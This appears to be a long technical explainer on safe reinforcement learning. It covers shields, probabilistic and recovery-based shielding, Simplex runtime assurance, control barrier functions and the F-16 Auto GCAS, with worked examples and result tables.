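Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are safe and that they interfere as little as possible.

The shield guarantees safety because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action is also in the region. An agent that starts in the region therefore always has an allowed action and never reaches a forbidden state, however badly it chooses among them.

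The proof of minimal interference shows that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. A shield that allowed the action would therefore not be safe in every environment the abstraction covers.

A shield interferes minimally only relative to a given abstraction. If the tank's pump in fact never delivers more than 1 litre a second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96 litres. The shield still blocks this above 93 litres, because the abstraction allows for an inflow of up to 2 litres a second. A more precise model would give the agent more freedom.

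Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually settle on an optimal policy in any MDP, and these proofs still apply with a shield if the environment and the shield together form an MDP. They form one if a post-shield always replaces the same choice in the same situation in the same way, or with the same probabilities, and the agent can see whatever the shield's response depends on. A robot that sees only "cell 4", without the bomb counter, would find that moving right sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and could not learn why. Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that relax their risk threshold as the agent becomes more skilled. The convergence proofs do not apply while the threshold is changing.

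*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about the agent's final reward. Safety filters do the same job as shields for continuous motion. Suppose the filter blocks an action only when it could take the system out of the largest region where safety can be maintained, and neither the filter nor the environment changes over time. If an agent trained behind this filter comes within ε of the best reward available there, the agent and filter together come within ε of the reward of the best safe policy.

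In the long run, a perfect filter reduces performance no more than the safety rule itself does, but a filter that is stricter than necessary can reduce it further. In the corridor, a shield that also blocked the step from cell 3 to cell 2 would be equally safe, but a robot that started in cell 4 could never reach a charging point in cell 2, however long it trained.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. A valid filter allowed no violations in any of five training runs on either task, and the car earned at least as much reward as it did under CPO or with no filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of the safe region, allowed some violations, but fewer than under CPO or with no filter.

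### What the original experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in five small worlds, all on one ordinary desktop processor.

| Test | What the shield enforced | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid | No crashes, and at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | No violations and faster learning |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | No violations and faster learning |
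| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes and faster learning |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | Not reported | No violations and about the same score |
| Water tank | The level and valve rules | Under 1 second | The same optimal policy, reached much sooner |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed, although its shield used a crude model that recorded only which walls were within 60 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it could make a quarter turn in 12 steps while travelling about 23 pixels forward, well within the 60-pixel range.

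In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable instruments to supply the same information.

Part of the faster learning came from the rankings. When the shield rejected several actions at once, the agent could learn about all of them in a single step. In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), however, reports that agents in a computer game did slightly better when they lost 100 points for each blocked action than when they were shielded without a penalty. Both kinds did better than agents without a shield. Whether penalties help probably depends on the task.

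Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, found that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones in tests on systems such as a bouncing ball. However, they used "post-shield" to mean a shield added only after training, so their result is better evidence for training with the shield on than for giving the agent a list of safe actions instead of replacing its unsafe choices. The pre-shielded agent for the bouncing ball also learned a simpler strategy, because it spent no time exploring unsafe situations.

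### Strengths and open difficulties

The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues includes a test with two delivery drones. They modelled the second drone as an enemy trying to cause a collision, so that the shield would work however that drone behaved. The shield handled collision avoidance, the hardest part of the task, so the shielded drone never collided and learned its delivery route in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

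Shields don't always speed up learning. According to the review, an agent may understand its task better if it has seen some unsafe states, and a restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best policy. In another test, where wind sometimes blew the drone off course, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around the buildings. That drone earned less reward than drones whose shields allowed a small risk.

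Shields are also difficult to compute for large models. The best methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The computation is even harder if the shield cannot observe the exact state. Finding the best policy can then be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Engineers can sometimes compute a more cautious shield that also blocks some safe actions. Similar problems arise when several agents each have their own shield and cannot observe everything the others observe.

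Shields are also poorly suited to making an agent finish its work. A shield can stop a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, because the drone could not arrive with an empty battery. But it is hard to say when a shield should force a delaying drone to move on, because the drone might have moved on by itself a moment later. The agent therefore needs some other incentive to be useful, such as its reward.

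### Shields in ordinary training code

For years, few people outside formal verification used shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the software. Most researchers train agents in Python, but Tempest, a program that computes shields for probabilistic environments, ran mainly from the command line. Users had to write their own code to read its output and connect the shield to the agent. They also had to describe the environment in a specialised modelling language that few of them knew.

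Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy removes much of this work. It is a Python library that connects to Gymnasium, the interface that many training programs use to communicate with simulated environments. They also built MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile characters. Shielding an agent in one of these worlds takes three steps:

1. One command writes a formal model of the world.
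2. TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state, once, before training begins.
3. The user chooses a risk threshold and puts a wrapper around the world, which tells the agent at each step which actions it may take.

If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones.

They compared agents with and without shields in two worlds, averaging over five runs. In one world, the agent had to pass some lava on tiles where it slipped sideways one time in ten. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an adversary patrolled the route to the goal, and the shield allowed no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded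 one never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

These results show that the software works and that shields can help a great deal when danger makes a task hard. They don't show what happens when the model is wrong, because MiniGridSafe generates the model from the world, so the two always match. For any other environment, users have to build a model and write a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. TempestPy also lists every state individually, which limits it to small worlds.

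Goodall and colleagues offer a second library, MASA-Safe-RL, which also works with Gymnasium and is at a very early stage, according to its documentation. A tutorial in MASA's *Shielding* adds coins to a small version of Pac-Man to show why a shield needs a simplified model. Each coin can be present or eaten, which doubles the number of states, so 20 coins multiply that number by more than a million. The coins don't change how dangerous the ghost is, so a model without them gives the same protection.

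### The agent can be a mystery, but the environment cannot

A shield requires no knowledge of how the agent works. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction uses only the specification, the abstraction, and the shield's observations of the agent's actions and the environment. Even an agent that tried to send the robot off the drop would get no further than cell 2. The agent's design affects only how well it learns, since its algorithm may need to accept a list of actions or see the shield's counter.

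The shield needs a correct abstraction. If the person who mapped the corridor had missed the ice, the map would show a safe way back from cell 1 to cell 2. Elimination would then stop after removing cell 0, and the shield would let the robot step onto the ice and slide into the drop. The proof would still be valid for the mapped corridor, but not for the real one. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". The shield also relies on its sensors, and it cannot correct a camera system that mistakes a wall for open space.

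A shield can stop blocking actions altogether if its abstraction is wrong. The shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so in Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent's side wins automatically if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A shield built exactly this way would allow every action from then on. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for any state outside the winning region, and it would make sense to use one here too.

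Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main drawback of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable. If the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, something has to specify which actions are safe in each state. This argument is convincing for an agent that may not make a single mistake. A robot in a real corridor needs to be given information about hazards in advance because it can't safely learn about them by trial and error, as an agent in a simulator can.

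## Shields when outcomes are uncertain

A classical shield doesn't work when every action carries even a tiny risk, as on the damp corridor floor. This is nearly always true outdoors, because a gust can catch a drone on any route.

A classical shield can also block far too many choices even when a perfectly safe route exists. Heck and colleagues tested an agent on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit 12.5% of the time, already within the limit of 20%, yet the classical shield allowed only 2% of its choices. The designers wanted a shield that enforces the 20% limit and otherwise does not restrict the agent.

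### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action by how it compares with the safest one available. Let r(s, a) be the probability of disaster if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible, and let rmin(s) be the lowest such probability in that state. The designers pick a number δ between 0 and 1, and the resulting δ-shield allows an action if

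δ × r(s, a) ≤ rmin(s).

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one available, and with δ = 1 it may take only the safest. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* points out that a relative threshold always leaves the agent at least one action. A fixed ceiling of 5% would block every action in a state where even the safest carried a 10% risk.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a task with service robots, and agents with the shield needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes. However, the shield doesn't enforce a limit on total risk. Heck and colleagues show this with an example that can be recast as a drone flight whose total crash risk is limited to 20%. The last leg carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. On each of the two earlier legs, the drone can take either a safe route or a shortcut with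 a 10% crash risk.

On the first leg, the safe route leaves a total risk of 0.1, and the shortcut raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. If the drone survives, the risks are the same on the second leg, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A drone that takes both will crash with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. On a longer flight with ten such shortcuts, the shield would allow all of them, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 69%.

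Changing δ doesn't help. With δ = 0.6, the shield blocks both shortcuts, although either one alone would be acceptable. No value of δ allows exactly one shortcut, because the shield doesn't account for the risks the drone has already taken and so treats both decisions the same way.

When the safest action carries no risk, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, so for any δ above zero the shield blocks every action with any risk, just as a classical shield would. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio.

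### Why no shield can do both jobs

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with a policy that is already within it. When the limit is zero, classical shields do both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states in which no shield can do both.

Suppose the wind carries a drone into an eastern or a western valley with equal probability. In either valley, the drone can land safely or dive to take a photograph, and a dive always ends in a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5.

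| Policy | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Land in both valleys | 0 | yes |
| Dive in the east, land in the west | 0.5 | yes |
| Land in the east, dive in the west | 0.5 | yes |
| Dive in both valleys | 1 | no |

Suppose the drone is in the eastern valley and tries to dive. If the shield blocks the dive, it interferes with the second policy, which is safe. If it allows the dive, it has to block dives in the west, or an agent with the fourth policy would certainly crash. But blocking dives in the west interferes with the third policy, which is also safe.

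The shield observes only the valley the drone ends up in, so it cannot determine whether a dive in the east is acceptable. That depends on what the drone would have done in the west, and only the drone's policy contains that information. Someone who could read the whole policy in advance could look it up in the table, but nobody can do this with a black-box agent.

A limit of 0.5 is far too high for a real drone, but the same conflict arises with a limit of one in a thousand if the wind carries the drone into each valley on one flight in a thousand.

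### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can fully meet both requirements, designers have to weaken one of them. Heck and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that didn't happen. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest choices, weighting each amount by the probability of reaching that point. In the flight with two shortcuts, the lowest possible risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the agent can add at most 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.09. The second would add another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

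The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. A dive in the eastern valley uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the whole allowance, and so does a dive in the west. The shield allows both, so an agent that always dives will always crash. The shield guarantees only that the choices made on the path it observes are consistent with some safe policy.

A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risks on the other branches. The agent has to make enough safe choices before the shield allows a risky one. On the flight, this shield blocks the first shortcut but allows the second, because by then the drone has flown the first leg safely. In the valleys it blocks both dives. It always enforces the limit, and it interferes only when some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. Heck and colleagues compare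 the two approaches to presuming the agent innocent and presuming it guilty.

A saturated shield fixes in advance where the agent may dive, for example by allowing dives in the east and forbidding them in the west. This keeps every agent within the limit, and the shield could not allow any additional policy without losing that guarantee. Allowing dives only in the west would do this equally well. The designers should choose between the two based on where the agent has more to gain, but the safety specification doesn't contain that information.

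Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one outright. Instead they build a shield from a log of choices the agent has tried to make. They start by allowing only the safest actions and then consider the logged choices one at a time. They add a choice if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield allows stays within the limit. The order matters, since adding an unimportant choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk to add a more useful one later.

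The shield can also add allowed actions while the agent is working, but only between episodes. Suppose it could add a dive in the middle of a flight, and it added the eastern dive whenever the drone was in the east and the western dive whenever it was in the west. The drone would then crash every time, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

The next table shows results for the agents that pursued reward without regard for safety, with the limit set at 20%. Each cell gives the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, followed by the probability of disaster.

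| Task | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built between episodes | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 2%, 0% | 74%, 12.5% | 94%, 12.5% | 97%, 12.5% |
| Power management | 77%, 0% | 100%, 47.9% | 87%, 6.2% | 91%, 9.7% |
| Drone delivery, small map | 21%, 0% | 100%, 24.0% | 54%, 16.0% | 66%, 20.0% |
| Drone delivery, large map | 16%, 0% | 92%, 13.9% | 73%, 19.7% | 74%, 20.0% |

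The δ-shield broke the limit on two of the four tasks. On the large map, it allowed more choices than the new shields at a lower risk, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand. The pessimistic shield was almost as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield did no better than the additive δ-shield.

The extra freedom requires some additional computing time and memory. On the large map, the classical shield handled about 2,200 decisions a second, the optimistic one 1,500, the pessimistic one 1,700 and the one that grew between episodes 900. The shields built from past choices needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 at most for the classical shield. This overhead is modest for a drone that makes a few decisions a second. Collecting enough choices is a bigger burden, because most of the shields built from logs needed about 40,000 steps to come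 close to their final permissiveness.

### Letting the agent divide up the risk

The impossibility theorem has a way around it if the agent says in advance how much risk it wants to take on each branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget, which starts at the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield enforces two rules:

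- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get a budget below the lowest risk achievable from there.

Before the wind determines which valley the drone enters, the agent has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the east and 0 to the west, which lets it dive only in the east. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each and dive half the time in whichever valley it enters. Because the agent commits to these values in advance, the shield no longer needs an assumption about the other valley.

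This method assumes that the designers know every transition probability that affects safety. If they do, any policy that bases its choices on the current state and budget stays within the limit, both during and after training. If they have also calculated the lowest achievable risks exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it. But the agent has to be built to assign budgets, so the method does not suit a finished black-box agent that only outputs actions.

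Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within limits ranging from 0.1% to 5% throughout training and needed at most 100,000 steps to learn each task. CPO and PPO with an adaptive penalty, which limit only the expected cost, also learned to satisfy the constraints, but neither earned a good reward on every task.

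### Probabilities estimated from data

People rarely know the exact probability that a robot will slip. They can estimate it by counting how often the robot slips, but an estimate that is slightly too low makes the shield too lenient. In a 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore replace each probability with an interval and build a shield for the worst values the intervals allow.

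Suppose a robot moves 100 times without slipping. A 95% confidence interval for its chance of slipping still runs from zero to 3.6%. After 10,000 moves without a slip, the upper end falls to 0.037%. A real shield needs wider intervals because all of them have to be right at once. No number of moves can prove that slipping is impossible, so the designers must know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for every possible transition.

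The shield now guarantees that the agent's risk stays within the limit only if every interval contains the true probability. In the experiments, the intervals were all correct with at least 95% confidence, so there was up to a 5% chance that the guarantee didn't apply. As data accumulate, the intervals shrink and the shield blocks fewer actions, so the best reward available under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy.

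The experiments used as few as 10 and as many as 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields based on simple estimates often broke the limit, while the robust shields kept to it. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. The tests are a weaker reason to trust these shields than the proof, because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A policy that fails one time in 20 has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure.

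Collecting the samples is difficult in practice because it means trying every action in every state many times, including the step onto the ice. That is easy in a simulator, but a simulator accurate enough to supply the right probabilities already contains much of the knowledge the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Learning the model during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) skip the separate round of sampling. They assume that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts training behind a rough shield, and its experience supplies the missing probabilities. By default, the shield is recalculated every 1,000 episodes.

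The designers have to decide how to treat an action whose estimated risk lies between, say, 10% and 30% when the threshold is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. An optimistic shield, in this context, uses the lower figure and allows it. But if a robust shield blocks an action because there is too little data about it, the agent never collects the data that might show the action to be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose an action at random.

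These random steps mean that training is not fully safe. The finished shield doesn't guarantee a limit on overall risk either, because it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores past risks. In a simulated aircraft task, the default version aimed for a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps, but 8.3% of episodes under its final policies were unsafe. Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones in this task, because they tended to keep the agent on a mediocre route it already knew.

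The adaptive shield helped a great deal in other tasks, including one in which the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing. Unshielded agents earned an average reward of 30.4 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes. A shield with the true probabilities reduced the crash rate to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.9. The adaptive shield reduced it to 3.9%, with a reward of 8.3, so not knowing the true probabilities mainly lowered the agent's reward.

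How far to look ahead can matter more than anything else. One task had a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Agents with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer took the dangerous road and ended 40.1% of episodes in an unsafe state, while agents with a lookahead of 100 steps or more took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. But in the gravity task, increasing the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps cut the reward from 8.3 to 1.2, while the risk fell only from about 4% to 1.5%.

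Updating the shield more often can lower reward and increase risk. In a task where an ant had to get past a predator, updates every 250 episodes produced a reward of −10.7 and a risk of 9.7%, compared with a reward of 5.3 and a risk of 4.5% for updates every 1,000 episodes. One likely reason is that each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy.

### Keeping a way back

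Recovery-based shields check whether a backup policy would still have a high enough probability of rescuing the agent after its next action. If so, the agent may take that action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply this idea to systems that move continuously and whose exact dynamics are unknown. They assume that designers already have a simple backup controller that can keep the system within a known region of safe states. They model the system's movement by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to data from experience. Before each action, the shield uses these predictions to check whether the backup controller could return the system to the safe region within a fixed number of steps.

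The designers divide the total permitted risk among the steps. If each check is accurate and the step limits add up to ε, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. For example, a total limit of 1% divided equally over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.001% per step. The shielded agents had no violations on a set of simulated control tasks and earned more reward than the safe learning methods they were compared with. The guarantee still depends on a proof that the backup controller works, which requires some knowledge of a system the method treats as unknown.

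*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup alongside the main policy, so it doesn't need a ready-made one. The backup learns only to avoid violations, and the main policy learns only to earn reward. If the designers know the transition probabilities, the overall limit holds from the first episode, provided that the backup is safe enough at the start. If they have to estimate the probabilities, the number of visits the guarantee requires to each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps ahead, ε′ is a margin of error smaller than the step's risk limit and |S| is the number of states. For 10 steps, a margin of 1% and 100 states, this product is already 100 million. In most of the experiments the shields met their limits anyway, so far less data is probably enough in practice.

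With known probabilities, RECREG can be compared directly with the 2025 shield that assigns risk budgets:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward, safety | Risk budgets: reward, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4, 95.1% | −26.0, 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00, 100% | 0.93, 97.8% |
| Coloured zones and bombs | 99% | 26.3, 99.7% | 19.0, 98.5% |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 0.995, 99.7% | 0.966, 99.3% |

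Both figures below the required level are within the margin of error. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, although in theory the risk budgets permit the best safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that an agent with risk budgets has many more options to learn about, because it must assign a number to every possible next state. The agent may therefore fail to find the best policy, which would limit the benefit of a shield that permits it.

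### When the agent cannot tell where it is

All these shields rely on knowing the current state. A robot with a poor camera may know only that it is in cell 2 or cell 3 of the corridor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr and colleagues track every state the agent could be in. Moving left from cell 2 would put the robot on the ice, so the shield blocks that move even if the robot is really in cell 3. Moving right leaves it in cell 3 or 4, and from there it can safely move in either direction.

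When the robot can't tell which of several states it is in, the shield needs an action that is safe in all of them. Such an action may not exist even if each state is safe on its own, because one state might require the robot to go left and another might require it to go right. The shield has to prevent the robot from getting into that kind of uncertainty, for example by making it look around first.

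This method needs only a list of possible transitions, without their probabilities, and guarantees that the agent never enters a forbidden state. Carr and colleagues tested it on six tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each. Unshielded agents violated the specification in an average of 3,153 episodes, and shielded agents never did. Phasing out the shield gradually led to 27 violations during training, and switching it off suddenly after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867. Telling the agent which states it might be in, without shielding it, helped it learn but didn't make it safe.

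The number of possible sets is a problem for larger tasks. Twenty states form more than a million sets, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that the model a shield needs grows exponentially. The absolute guarantee also brings back the damp floor problem, since a single improbable transition can rule out an action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism and instead aims to limit the probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps.

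*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) handles both uncertain perception and uncertain probabilities. It starts from a shield designed for an agent with perfect perception and builds a new one, which allows an action only if the original shield would probably have allowed it. Suppose the robot's camera indicates cell 3, where moving left is allowed, and the data imply that this is right with a probability of between 97% and 99%. Otherwise the robot is in cell 2, where moving left is forbidden. The new shield compares the lowest estimate, 97%, with a threshold, so it allows the robot to move left if the threshold is 95% but blocks the move if it is 98%. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so a robot that often takes a 3% chance of stepping onto the ice will probably step onto it eventually.

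## Backup controllers and safety filters in aircraft and vehicles

A shield for a small grid can check every cell in advance, but a car or an aircraft has a continuous range of positions and speeds that nobody can list in full. Control engineers were working on this problem two decades before Alshiekh and colleagues published their shields. In the engineers' approach, called runtime assurance, a wrapper overrides the main controller when necessary. The main controller can be a neural network, an old program that nobody fully understands, or a human pilot.

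### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses the fear of updating software in factories. In one of its scenarios, researchers find a way to improve a plant's output, but the line manager refuses to install it because the last change to the control program stopped the whole process. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote doesn't help. If only a minority of the computers get the new program, it is always outvoted, and if a majority get it, a bug in it can bring down the plant.

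Their Simplex architecture runs two different controllers. The primary controller performs well but is too complex to verify. The backup performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it can keep the system safe. A monitor decides which of them is in charge. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a version that repeats these steps many times a second:

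1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state that the action would lead to.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover, just as the car heading for a cliff had to slow down long before the edge.

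Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the primary controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the wall is 44 metres away, accelerating for a tenth of a second would leave the car 42.0 metres from the wall and needing 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the wall is 43 metres away, the car would have only 41.0 metres left, so the backup brakes immediately and the car stops 3 metres short.

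### Why the primary controller needs no proof

The proof works like the one for a shield's winning region. Here, the region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the car safe. The monitor allows only actions that keep the car in this region, and the backup also keeps it there, so the car stays safe whatever the primary controller proposes.

This means engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the proof. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited audience members to change the control software while it was running and add any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but couldn't make it worse.

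The proof requires a correct backup, a correct monitor and an accurate model. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the simple software. A primary controller that could overwrite the monitor's memory or use up all the processor's time would defeat the safeguard.

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example of an aircraft with a simple backup. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that model. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The 777 should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

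*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup while the system is running instead of proving in advance that it works. For example, a neural network might propose a complete plan for bringing a vehicle to rest. The monitor accepts the plan only if, in simulation, the vehicle stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can safely remain. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In a case study on groups of F-16 fighters, this prevented collisions even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

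Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra components cost money, can fail and give attackers more targets.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A car that intervenes only with full braking is unpleasant to ride in, and rapid switching can wear out machinery. A safety filter can instead change the requested action as little as possible. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which determines which actions are safe in continuous motion, much as a shield's list of safe actions does on a grid.

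The designers choose a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. For the car, they can use the distance to spare after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. (More generally, αh can be any suitable function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero.)

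The condition allows h to shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. If a car starts with h above zero, h therefore never becomes negative. A set of states is called forward invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside (*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, 2025).

The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed v changes at the car's acceleration a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

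a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table applies this limit to the same car, at 20 metres per second with α = 1 per second.

| Distance to the wall | Distance to spare, h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | +5 |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 |

If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the filter allows it at 80 metres. At 60 metres the filter holds the speed constant, at 50 metres it brakes gently, and at 40 metres it brakes fully. With α = 2, the car could still hold its speed at 50 metres, but the filter would have to brake more sharply later.

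The car always has at least one permitted action, because full braking keeps h constant. This depends on a good choice of h. The distance d alone would not work, because its rate of change is determined by the speed, which the brakes can't change instantly, so the filter would intervene too late.

The brakes must also slow the vehicle as quickly as the formula assumes. To allow for a wet road, the designers could set b to 2.5 instead of 5. The filter would then start full braking at 80 metres, even on a dry road.

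Filters like this already protect real machines. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people submit code over the internet to control a swarm of small robots. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so the laboratory treats the programs as black boxes and uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions.

### Finding the safe set

The formula for the car comes from school physics, but finding h for a more complicated machine can be the hardest part of the job. Reachability analysis, another way to find the safe set, calculates for each state whether the best possible control could still avoid disaster. The states from which disaster is avoidable form the largest set that any filter can protect. The method is the continuous version of working backwards from the drop in the corridor.

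The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, stores its results on a grid. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a car described by its position and speed, and a trillion for a machine with six variables. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables. The paper builds on DeepReach, which uses a neural network to approximate the results for larger systems, but someone then has to check how reliable the approximation is.

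Changing surroundings can be a problem even for a small system. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a robot exploring an unknown place would, strictly speaking, need a new solution every time its sensors updated its picture of the surroundings.

An option that needs less computation is to choose one backup manoeuvre and simulate it from the current state. This may miss some states from which a better manoeuvre could recover, but a computer can run the simulation many times a second without mapping the whole safe set.

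### Saving pilots from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way. It prevents accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents, which killed 24 people, according to a test engineer quoted by DefenceTalk.

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

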